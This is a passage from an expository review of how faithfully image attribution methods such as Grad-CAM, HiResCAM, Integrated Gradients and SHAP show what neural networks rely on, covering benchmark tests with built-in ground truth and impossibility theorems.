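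However, a histogram records how often each value occurs but not where, so moving all the bright pixels to the wrong place would leave this score unchanged. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP also ranked slightly below completely random maps. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The new versions usually did better than the original, but all three scored between 0.52 and 0.74, which is too low to settle which attribution method is best.

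The maps from all ten methods they tested changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, so all ten passed if the test is treated as pass or fail. Other methods still fail, including SplitLRP, one of the methods *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces. The paper randomised the last three layers of a VGG-16 and found that SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Like Eigen-CAM's maps, they can't explain why the network chose one class over another. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports how similar maps are to the originals after randomising every layer, which avoids the problem of lower layers keeping their trained weights.

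Failing the test on a suitable task is therefore good evidence against a method, but passing it means only that the weights have some effect on the map. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM maps, for example, change when the weights do, yet they can highlight regions that have no effect on the class score.

### Grad-CAM's averaging step

Grad-CAM can highlight regions the model does not use because its second step averages the gradient over each feature map to give the map a single weight. For example, a 2×2 feature map might have two active cells, of which only the top left affects the class score. If that cell's gradient is 1, the average gradient is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by 0.25, so it also highlights the active cell that does not affect the score.

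| Cell | Feature map | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Multiplied cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Grad-CAM map makes the top right cell half as bright as the top left one, even though the top right cell's gradient is zero. Averaging the gradients can also hide cells that matter. If the top right gradient were −1 instead of 0, the average would be 0 and the whole map would be blank. Multiplying each cell's activation by its own gradient would give 4 and −2, which correctly shows that one cell raises the score and the other lowers it.

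Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and adds up the results over all feature maps Aₖ:

L(i, j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) × ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. When a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the class score S is a weighted sum of all the cells in those maps plus a constant b, and the gradient at each cell is its weight. The cells of the HiResCAM map therefore add up to S − b, and each is its location's contribution to the score.

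Whether the choice between the two methods matters depends on how the network ends:

| After the last feature maps | Examples | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fully connected layer | Modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 | Exact | Can be wrong |
| Averaging of each map, then one fully connected layer | Standard ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | Exact | Same map as HiResCAM |
| Several fully connected layers | VGG-16 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

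In the second row, the network averages each feature map, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a map and averaging it changes nothing. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-50, the network used in many of the removal tests. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't extend to transformers, such as the breast-scan model of Poolpol and colleagues. On that model, HiResCAM got worse deletion scores than Grad-CAM.

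To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without averaging. They trained both on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object, and calculated how far each Grad-CAM map was from the exact contributions. The average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, as the proof guarantees, so this result adds no evidence.

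They also showed online workers 250 pairs of maps from the modified ResNet without saying which method had made each map. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects, with an average IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM's. Grad-CAM's maps were therefore more plausible and would have done better on a localisation score, although they were less accurate.

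The error can also make a good model look bad. In two chest scan examples from Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might wrongly conclude that the model had learned a shortcut.

### A network that can't see part of the image

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tests whether heatmaps highlight regions a model does not use. Its test network provably ignores part of every photograph, so any heat in that part is an error.

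They began with theory, for a small network with one convolutional layer, pooling and one fully connected layer. They set the weights that connect the lower half of the feature maps to the output to zero and drew all the others at random from a normal distribution. If the number of filters V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM heat at a cell satisfies

expected heat ≥ K × (V − 20)/√V × ‖m‖

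where K is a positive constant that depends on the size of the network and the spread of its weights, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch of image behind the cell. The bound is positive for any patch that isn't completely black, including patches in the lower half.

The theorem concerns only an average over networks with random weights and doesn't cover trained networks. With random weights, the weighted sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the average is positive even though the cell is highlighted in only about half of the networks.

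Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet. Its last feature maps have 14 rows, and the researchers fixed the weights for the lower nine at zero throughout training. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24%) can't affect any class score. The network still works reasonably well, with the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network with no weights fixed at zero.

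They then made 200 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. For half of the images, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. For the rest, they asked an image generator for pictures of one animal stacked on another. They measured the heat in the strip as

μ = 100 × √(sum of squared heat in the strip) / √(sum of squared heat in the whole map)

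The score is 100 times the square root of the strip's share of the squared heat, not the percentage of heat in the strip. A score of 22.7 therefore means that the strip contains about 5% of the squared heat. A map that is equally bright everywhere would score about 49, because the strip covers 24% of the map. A 2025 summary by Taimeskhanov and colleagues adds Opti-CAM to the comparison.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
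|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the strip of the image that the network can't use. These methods give each feature map a single weight for the whole image, so they highlight an animal in the strip if it activates the same feature maps as the animal above it. Eigen-CAM did about as badly as a uniform map, which is unsurprising because it doesn't use the class score.

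This proves that these methods can highlight regions a network doesn't use, even when the network is trained and fairly accurate. It doesn't show how large the error is in an ordinary VGG-16. The weights there also vary by location, but nine rows of them haven't been forced to zero, so the contrast between used and unused regions is probably smaller.

HiResCAM's perfect score also has a limit, because a cell of a feature map depends on more than the patch of photograph beneath it. The network uses only the top five rows of cells, which cover the top 80 rows of pixels when software lays the map over the photograph. But each cell depends on pixels far outside its own tile, so the top 170 rows of pixels can affect the class score. HiResCAM gives zero to the nine blocked rows of cells, which blanks out the strip that the network cannot use and about 90 rows of pixels above it that can affect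 the score. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore applies to the cells of the last feature maps, and a dark area on the photograph may still contain pixels that the network relies on.

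## How do heatmaps do when the right answer is built in?

For the network with the unseen strip, we know part of the right answer, because any heat in the strip must be an error. Other researchers have designed tests where they know more of it because they control which pixels can affect a class score, which pixels can predict the label, or how the model computes its output.

### Four photographs in a grid

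Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested heatmaps on grids of two by two photographs. In an existing test, the grid pointing game (GridPG), the photographs show four different classes and an ordinary network processes the whole grid. A heatmap for one class should highlight the photograph of that class, and its score is

L = positive heat in the right photograph / positive heat in the whole grid

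An even spread of heat scores 0.25, and a perfect map scores 1. GridPG uses only photographs that the network classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99, on the assumption that each contains little evidence for the other classes. But two breeds of dog share many features. If both are in the grid, the second dog can raise the network's score for the first dog's breed. A faithful heatmap should then highlight both dogs, which can give it a low GridPG score.

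Rao and colleagues removed this uncertainty with a test called DiFull, for "fully disconnect". They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each its own classifier, so each class score depends on only one photograph. Any heat on the other three is an error. They also put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of a class whether or not the network uses it. In a follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and Schiele note that a disconnected photograph cannot influence the score, whereas a patch blacked out in a removal test still can, through its shape and position.

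They ran both tests on two networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 heatmaps per method. They computed every method's maps at several depths because Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, while gradient methods go back to the pixels.

| Method | GridPG, maps at the pixels | GridPG, maps at the last layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Near chance | About as good as Grad-CAM | Near perfect at every depth |
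| Grad-CAM | Poor | Good | Worse than on GridPG, even at the last layer |
| Occlusion | Weaker | Better | Good, slightly worse at later layers |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The near-perfect DiFull scores are less impressive than they look. Integrated Gradients can't highlight a disconnected pixel, because the gradient there is always zero. The method would get the same score if it highlighted all the wrong places inside the right photograph, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't check this.

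Grad-CAM did worse on DiFull because it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, and a map that highlights them equally scores 0.5. The cause is again Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. This averaging is harmless at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-18, but DiFull restricts the network's own averaging to one photograph, which makes the gradient zero everywhere else. The result shows that Grad-CAM can highlight an irrelevant copy of an object, but not that it does so at the last layer of an unmodified ResNet-18.

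On GridPG, much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from the layer it explains. Rao and colleagues also removed this advantage on VGG-11 by blurring pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps. After smoothing with a window 257 pixels wide, on grids 448 pixels wide, these maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM's did. Blurring cancels out positive and negative scores of nearby pixels, leaving the net contribution of each area. It also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, which means they succeeded and failed on more of the same grids. But blurring gradient times input maps brought no such improvement on ResNet-18. The 2023 study found similar patterns on deeper networks. It also found that LRP could beat every other method, but only with rules carefully chosen for the network.

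### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

Researchers can also design the images, instead of changing the network, so that only one region predicts the label. Domeniconi and colleagues placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. They varied the shapes' colour, size, rotation and position, and used the same range of backgrounds for all six classes. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so the researchers assumed that the networks relied on the shapes and counted any heat on the background as an error.

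The design prevents the networks from using the background as a shortcut, but some background pixels still matter. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network has to check the inside, which is background when the circle is empty. Filling it with the circle's colour would change the correct answer. A network may also need only part of a shape, such as one corner of a triangle, so it can be highly accurate without using every pixel of the shape.

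Domeniconi and colleagues used these images mainly to check the scores that researchers use when they have no ground truth. They compared maps from ten attribution methods with the true shapes and looked at which scores agreed with this comparison. Average Drop agreed least, which fits the fact that uninformative maps can easily do well on it. Their own score, ARCC, agreed best. It combines ROAD with rewards for small maps and for maps that stay the same when the method runs again on an image dimmed outside the highlighted area. The reward for small maps may have helped because the dataset deliberately includes very small objects. On a second artificial dataset, ARCC was not clearly better than ROAD.

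*Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) compares 13 attribution methods on three datasets in which a formula determines the correct answer from simple image properties, such as how often a pattern occurs. Methods based on gradients and backpropagation matched the ground truth better than perturbation methods and class activation maps, but produced noisier maps. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti criticise this approach because the formula defines what matters in general rather than in a particular image.

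### Pixels that help without predicting the class

A pixel can be useful to a model even if it carries no information about the class. Suppose a model has to decide from two pixels whether an object is present. Pixel 1 is where the object would be. Its brightness is the lighting plus 1 if the object is there, and the lighting minus 1 if it isn't. Pixel 2 is on a bare wall and records only the lighting.

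| Object | Lighting | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 − pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Absent | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Present | 7 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Absent | 7 | 6 | 7 | −1 |

A value of 6 in pixel 1 can mean an object in dim light or no object in bright light. Pixel 2 has the same values with and without the object, so it is useless on its own. But subtracting it from pixel 1 cancels the lighting and gives the right answer every time. Statisticians call a variable like pixel 2 a suppressor. The model's weights are 1 and −1, so a plain gradient map makes both pixels equally bright.

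Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, studied suppressors in images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contained one or two tetrominoes, the four-block pieces from Tetris, on a background of noise or a photograph. In most of the tasks, the model had to tell a T-shaped piece from an L-shaped one. In the XOR task, both pieces were present, each added to or subtracted from the background, and the class depended on whether the two had the same sign. For one set of backgrounds, Clark and colleagues smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels had similar values. Pixels next to a piece then reveal the noise underneath it, which makes them suppressors.

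They trained three kinds of model, including a small convolutional network, on 40,000 images per task and tested 16 attribution methods. One of their scores was the share of heat that falls on the pieces:

score = heat on the pieces / heat in the whole image

This score does not penalise a map for leaving out part of a piece, since a model might not use all of it. No method was best throughout. Most did worse with smoothed noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. But in three of the four tasks, the smoothed version also gave the pieces less weight relative to the noise, so suppressors may not explain the whole decline. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the attribution methods on XOR and on a task where the pieces moved and rotated.

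### Is it an error to highlight a suppressor?

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues count heat on a suppressor as a false positive. They follow the argument in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) that a feature should count as important only if it has a genuine statistical relationship with the correct answer.

This view rests on what people want from heatmaps. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one region of the brain and uses a sensor over a healthy region to subtract noise. A heatmap that highlights both regions could lead a doctor to think the healthy one is involved. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor in the real world can have no effect on the outcome the model predicts.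 *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) distinguishes suppressors from confounders, which are related to the correct answer in the training data but may not be elsewhere. A heatmap can't distinguish the two, although a confounder is a reason to distrust the model and a suppressor may just make it more accurate.

However, the model does rely on pixel 2. If a fault fixes that pixel at 0, the differences in the table become 6, 4, 8 and 6, and the model reports an object every time. An engineer would want to know about this dependence, and a heatmap that left pixel 2 dark would hide it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the data from ground truth about the model, and choose the latter. They think an explanation should describe what influences the prediction, even if the model relies on something undesirable.

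If relying on a feature means that the output changes when the feature changes, a heatmap that highlights a suppressor is therefore faithful. Clark and colleagues have shown that heatmaps are a poor guide to which parts of an image contain information about its class, which matters to a doctor looking for a disease. But the false positives they count may still correctly show what the model relies on.

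Clark and colleagues' definition also has trouble with their own XOR task. Each piece is added half the time and subtracted half the time in both classes, so neither piece predicts the class on its own, just as pixel 2 doesn't, although the two pieces together do. They can count the pieces as important because their definition also includes features linked to the class "by construction", but nobody has that information for an ordinary photograph.

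There is a way to remove suppressors from an explanation of a linear model. Instead of using a pixel's weight, one can compute how the pixel varies together with the model's output over the dataset:

score of pixel i = Cov(xᵢ, output)

In the four cases above, the covariance is 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2. Gjølbye and colleagues extend this to other models with PatternLocal, which approximates the model by a weighted sum around one image, then computes the covariance between each feature and that sum over similar images. On the XOR task, it outperformed every other method they tested. But they tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which is impossible when the answers are unknown. PatternLocal is also designed to leave out a dependence that an engineer may need to find.

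### Models with a known mechanism

Another way to know what a model does is to choose its weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this for small networks that each perform one simple operation, then compares attribution scores with the expected ones. Most of these networks take tables of numbers rather than images, but many of the same attribution methods are used for both.

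One network has "cancelling" features, which can switch off the effect of others. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Another network has interacting features, where one feature changes the weight of another. The table shows the mean squared error of four methods (lower is better). KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted sum to the model's outputs.

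| Method | Plain weighted sum | Interacting features | Cancelling features | Cancelling features, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

A simple function shows why the gradient methods struggle with cancellation:

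f(x, c) = ReLU(x − 10c)

With x = 3 and c = 0, the output is 3. Setting c to 1 reduces the output to 0. The gradient is then zero for both inputs, there and along the whole straight path from the reference (0, 0), so Integrated Gradients gives both a score of 0. Shapley values also include the case where x is added before c, which raises the output to 3 and then returns it to 0. Averaged over both orders, x gets 1.5 and c gets −1.5.

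Even here, the correct scores depend on how they are defined as well as on the mechanism. Removing c raises the output by 3 and removing x changes nothing, so if scores are defined by single removals, the correct ones are −3 for c and 0 for x. Lee and colleagues also had to choose a definition, and derived their expected scores by setting inputs to a reference value.

Networks with a built-in right answer are useful for finding software errors. DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, should give no credit to features that raise all class scores equally, because these can't affect the predicted probabilities. But a popular software library's version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a network with such features. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. With ordinary photographs, they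 might have mistaken the faulty maps for a peculiarity of the model.

Lee and colleagues trained networks to recognise shapes or dinosaurs in images with textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds did not predict the object, 94–96% of the heat for a convolutional network fell on the object, depending on the heatmap method. For a vision transformer, 68–71% did. They suspect that the transformer uses more of the background because it can relate any two parts of an image from the start. This is plausible, but the heatmaps may also be less accurate for transformers. We can't tell from this test which explanation is right, because the networks learned their own solutions.

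### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measure what a trained network relies on instead of assuming it. They generated 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can draw the same bird again without its beak, so the scene behind the beak becomes visible and there is no need for a grey patch or a blur. The training images include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species they could still belong to, so these images are not out of distribution. The importance of a part is the fall in the class score when it disappears:

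importance = S(whole bird) − S(bird without the part)

To score a heatmap, Hesse and colleagues add up the heat within each part and compare the resulting ranking of the parts with their ranking by measured importance. The importance ranking is specific to each network, so it differs between a network that identifies a species by its tail and one that uses the wings.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods, scoring them on several further measures. All tended to find the important areas but were weak at ranking the parts. BagNet, the network that adds up evidence from small squares, had the best overall result. Integrated Gradients did best on average among methods that work on any network. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small.

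The key covers only the effect of removing one part at a time, so if wings and a tail are each enough to identify a species, both may look unimportant, like the two dogs. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the network as if it processed each part separately, but argue that heatmaps do the same because they give each region its own score.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied the same procedure to black-and-white silhouettes of these birds, using a ResNet-50. They compared six methods with the measured importance in several ways, and the table shows two of them, similarity and AUC. Similarity takes the smaller of the heat and the measured importance at each pixel and adds these values up, so 1 is a perfect match. AUC measures whether important pixels get more heat than randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME, like KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum to the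 network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME comes last on similarity and first on AUC, so the ranking depends on the measure. LIME and KernelSHAP have an advantage on AUC because they first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background. The similarity scores also vary greatly between images, with a standard deviation of 0.43 for Integrated Gradients, and the differences between the averages are small by comparison.

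The key also gives every pixel of a part the same importance. Removing a whole wing shows how much the wing matters, but not which of its pixels matter. A silhouette has no detail inside its outline, so a network could recognise a wing from its edge alone. A map that highlighted only the edge would then get a low similarity score even if it were faithful.

### From test tasks to photographs

A method that fails on a simple task with a known answer can't be right in general, and anyone who trusts it on photographs needs a reason to think it won't fail there too. Success is harder to generalise from. Edge detectors did well on tetrominoes, which have sharp outlines. Gjølbye and colleagues also tried them on brain scans with artificial lesions, and the detectors missed the lesions in the examples shown, which lack clear edges. A real attribution method could also benefit from sharp outlines,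 and a test with only tetrominoes would not reveal this.

Networks can also solve an artificial task in a way its designers did not plan. In one of the tetromino tasks, every image has either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right. Clark and colleagues count both places as important in every image, because an empty corner is as informative as a full one. But a network can solve the task using only one corner. A faithful map of that network would leave the other corner dark, and a score based on heat in both corners would penalise it. Measuring importance on the network itself, as *FunnyBirds* does, avoids this problem.

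Conversely, a method may fail worse on a handcrafted network than in practice. On cancelling features, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the handcrafted network to 0.060 on trained ones, about the same as the error of Shapley values estimated by sampling. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish completely.

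BagNet also came first in Hesse and colleagues' later single-deletion test on ImageNet, which is some evidence that the results carry over to photographs. But on the artificial birds, the order of the methods changed with the network. RISE and gradient times input, for example, swapped places between architectures, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another, even on the same images.

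## Can any attribution method be proved to show what matters?

Every test so far covers particular networks and images, so a method that does well may still fail on the next network. A proof could rule that out. HiResCAM has one, but it applies only to the cells of the last feature maps, and only in networks whose final layers are simple enough. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, cannot have such a guarantee for neural networks in general.

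### Using a heatmap to answer a question

Bilodeau and colleagues treat an attribution as evidence in a hypothesis test. A user asks a yes-or-no question about how a model behaves near a given input, such as "Would the output rise if this feature increased a little?" The user then answers it by applying a rule to the attribution scores, such as "yes if the feature's score is positive". The rule can be as complicated as the user likes, use the scores of all features and involve chance.

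Two numbers describe how good the rule is, and both are worst cases over all the models that someone might be looking at:

sensitivity = lowest chance of answering "yes" among models for which "yes" is right

specificity = lowest chance of answering "no" among models for which "no" is right

A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the heatmap and says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any other percentage also gives a total of 1, so a rule beats guessing only if its total is higher. The theorem states that if the attribution method is complete and linear, and the class of possible models is rich enough, then for every rule

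sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The theorem covers practical questions. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would change the decision, a problem researchers call algorithmic recourse. A hospital may want to know whether its tumour detector's output would change if the small cross on an X-ray were fainter.

### Three models with the same score

Three models with a single input each are enough to show the problem. Each model outputs 0 at the reference input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 1. Between these points, the first model's output rises steadily. The second's rises to 1.5 at an input of 0.75 and then falls to 1. The third's reaches 1 at an input of 0.5 and stays there.

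| Model | Formula | Output at 0.75 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | x | 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Overshooting | min(2x, 3 − 2x) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Levelling off | min(2x, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from the reference to the input. For the overshooting model, the gradient is 2 for the first three quarters of the path and −2 for the last quarter, so the average is 1. The other two models also get 1. Any complete method must give the same score, because the scores must add up to the rise in the output and there is only one input.

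If the input increases from 1 to 1.1, the steady model's output rises, the overshooting model's output falls, and the third model's output does not change. Someone who sees only the score of 1 can't tell which model they have. If they answer "yes, it will rise" with probability q when the score is 1, the steady model limits their sensitivity to at most q, and the overshooting model limits their specificity to at most 1 − q. The sum of sensitivity and specificity therefore can't exceed 1, whatever q is.

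A score of zero can also mislead. Suppose a model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its input goes from a baseline of 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily back to 0 as the input reaches its actual value of 1. Integrated Gradients gives the input a score of 0. But reducing the input from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.2, and reducing it to 0.5 raises the output to 1. A model can therefore respond strongly to changes in a dark area of a heatmap.

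### What the theorem assumes

With many inputs, the scores of the other features might provide extra clues. Linearity rules this out. In general, it means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The proof needs it for models that add up a separate function of each feature, where each feature's score should come from its own function alone:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

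score of feature i = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the feature's value in the reference. (SHAP compares the output with an average over many references, but the argument is the same.) The argument about the single input in the example now applies to each feature. For any two models of this form that behave differently near the input, one can make all their scores match by changing their functions only further away. The models still behave differently near the input, but no rule can tell them apart from their scores.

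The class of models therefore has to be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input can vary independently of the total rise from the reference. This is a weak requirement. For inputs of 0 or more, the overshooting model is 2x − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.75), and the one that levels off is 2x − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5), so a network with a couple of units can compute either.

A weighted sum is too simple for the theorem to apply. If its output rises by 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, the weight must be 1, and the output at 1.1 must be 1.1. HiResCAM's guarantee relies on this. In the networks it covers, the class score is a weighted sum of the cells in the last feature maps, so a cell's contribution can be used to predict how the score will change if the cell changes.

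The theorem is also limited to questions about the neighbourhood of the input. In the example, a score of 1 correctly measures how far the output would fall if the input returned to the reference, which is 1 in all three models. Scores aren't guaranteed to measure such changes in general, because features can interact. In the two-dog example, Integrated Gradients gives each dog 0.5, but removing one doesn't change the output.

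### Does the worst case matter in practice?

A worst case over all possible models may include many that no training run would produce. Three lines on a graph show that a score can mislead, but not that it often does. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average case, but any average depends on an assumption about which models are likely. Nobody can write down the distribution of networks that training produces, so experiments on trained networks are a better guide.

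For images, Bilodeau and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They treated each pixel as a feature and tested a sample of ten. Anyone can check a claim about one pixel by changing it and rerunning the network. All the attribution methods they tested performed about as well as guessing on all three datasets.

This is strong evidence against reading a heatmap pixel by pixel, but few people read one that way. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and a network can usually do without any one of them because its neighbours contain nearly the same information. Changing one pixel may have only a tiny effect, and the direction of that effect may depend on the kind of local jitter that SmoothGrad tries to average out. A doctor looks at a bright area of hundreds of pixels, and a method that fails on single pixels could still be useful there. In the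 single-deletion test by Hesse and colleagues, for example, the methods did better on large patches than on small ones.

However, the theorem also applies to larger regions, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend their analysis to groups of features. The three models show why if their input is the average brightness of a patch of 100 pixels, all with the value 1. For each model, Integrated Gradients gives every pixel 0.01, so the patch gets a total of 1. Yet brightening the whole patch raises the output of one model, lowers that of another and has no effect on the third. Whether trained networks respond to whole regions in this way is an empirical question that an experiment on ten single pixels can't settle.

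The paper's practical advice is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. This can answer the question more reliably than a complicated attribution method.

### What the gradient can answer

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it correctly answers questions about infinitesimal changes, which a gradient measures by definition, while complete and linear methods can still fail. In the three models, the gradients at the input are 1, −2 and 0, which correctly show that the first model is rising, the second is falling and the third is flat.

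The gradient can mislead when the change is larger than infinitesimal. For the overshooting model, a gradient of −2 implies that lowering the input raises the output. This is true down to 0.75, where the output peaks. Extrapolating to an input of 0 gives an output of 3, but the real output is 0.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out when a gradient gives a user information about a model's predictions on other inputs. They take all the models in a class that make a given prediction for a given input, then keep only those that would also produce the given explanation. The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions, on a large enough random sample of other inputs, that was possible before. Otherwise, the user has learned nothing from it about how the model behaves on new inputs.

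If a model is known to be a weighted sum plus a constant, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the gradient and the prediction at one point determine the whole function. But if the model might differ from a weighted sum by smooth wiggles too small to matter for any prediction, the gradient becomes completely uninformative. A wiggle can be very small in height and still steep enough to give the gradient at one point almost any value.

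Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is equally uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't help, since the slope can still change abruptly right next to the input. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it can change. For example, suppose the gradient is 1 at the input and can't change by more than 4 per unit of distance. If the input increases by d, the change in the output must lie between

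d − 2d² and d + 2d²

For an increase of 0.1, the output changes by between 0.08 and 0.12, so it is certain to rise. For an increase of 1, the output changes by between −1 and 3, so it could rise or fall.

They find the same pattern for SHAP, which uses the model's outputs at points much further from the input than the gradient does. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth is limited. They conclude that the problem lies less with particular methods than with trying to summarise an arbitrarily complicated function by a few numbers at one point.

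These proofs cover tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to future work. They do note a parallel in image classifiers, where gradient maps of ordinary networks tend to be noisy, while those of networks trained to resist small disturbances of the image are often easier for people to interpret. An ordinary ReLU network doesn't strictly meet their condition, because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. They show that the gradient only needs to be stable around the particular input, but Smilkov and colleagues saw it change sharply between images that looked identical. The requirement for being "informative" is also weak, since an explanation meets it by ruling out anything at all. The positive results therefore don't show that a gradient map of a well-behaved network answers the user's question.

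### Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem

Grad-CAM is neither complete nor linear in the sense that Bilodeau and colleagues require. *GRALIS* (2026), which proposes a common framework for attribution methods, notes that Grad-CAM's scores don't add up to the output and that its final ReLU makes it nonlinear. Suppose two models share their convolutional layers, and before the ReLU their maps have the values 3 and −2 in the same cell. Grad-CAM shows 1 there for the sum of the two models, but the separate maps show 3 and 0, which add up to 3. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) similarly notes that the cells of a map from the older CAM method don't add up to the class probability once negative values are removed and the map is rescaled for display.

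So the theorem doesn't prove that Grad-CAM fails, but falling outside the theorem doesn't make Grad-CAM more reliable. Grad-CAM uses only the activations and gradients for the actual image. Two networks can agree on both and still respond differently when the image changes noticeably, so the argument about gradients applies to Grad-CAM's maps too. The experiments with the unseen strip also showed that Grad-CAM can highlight areas that have no effect.

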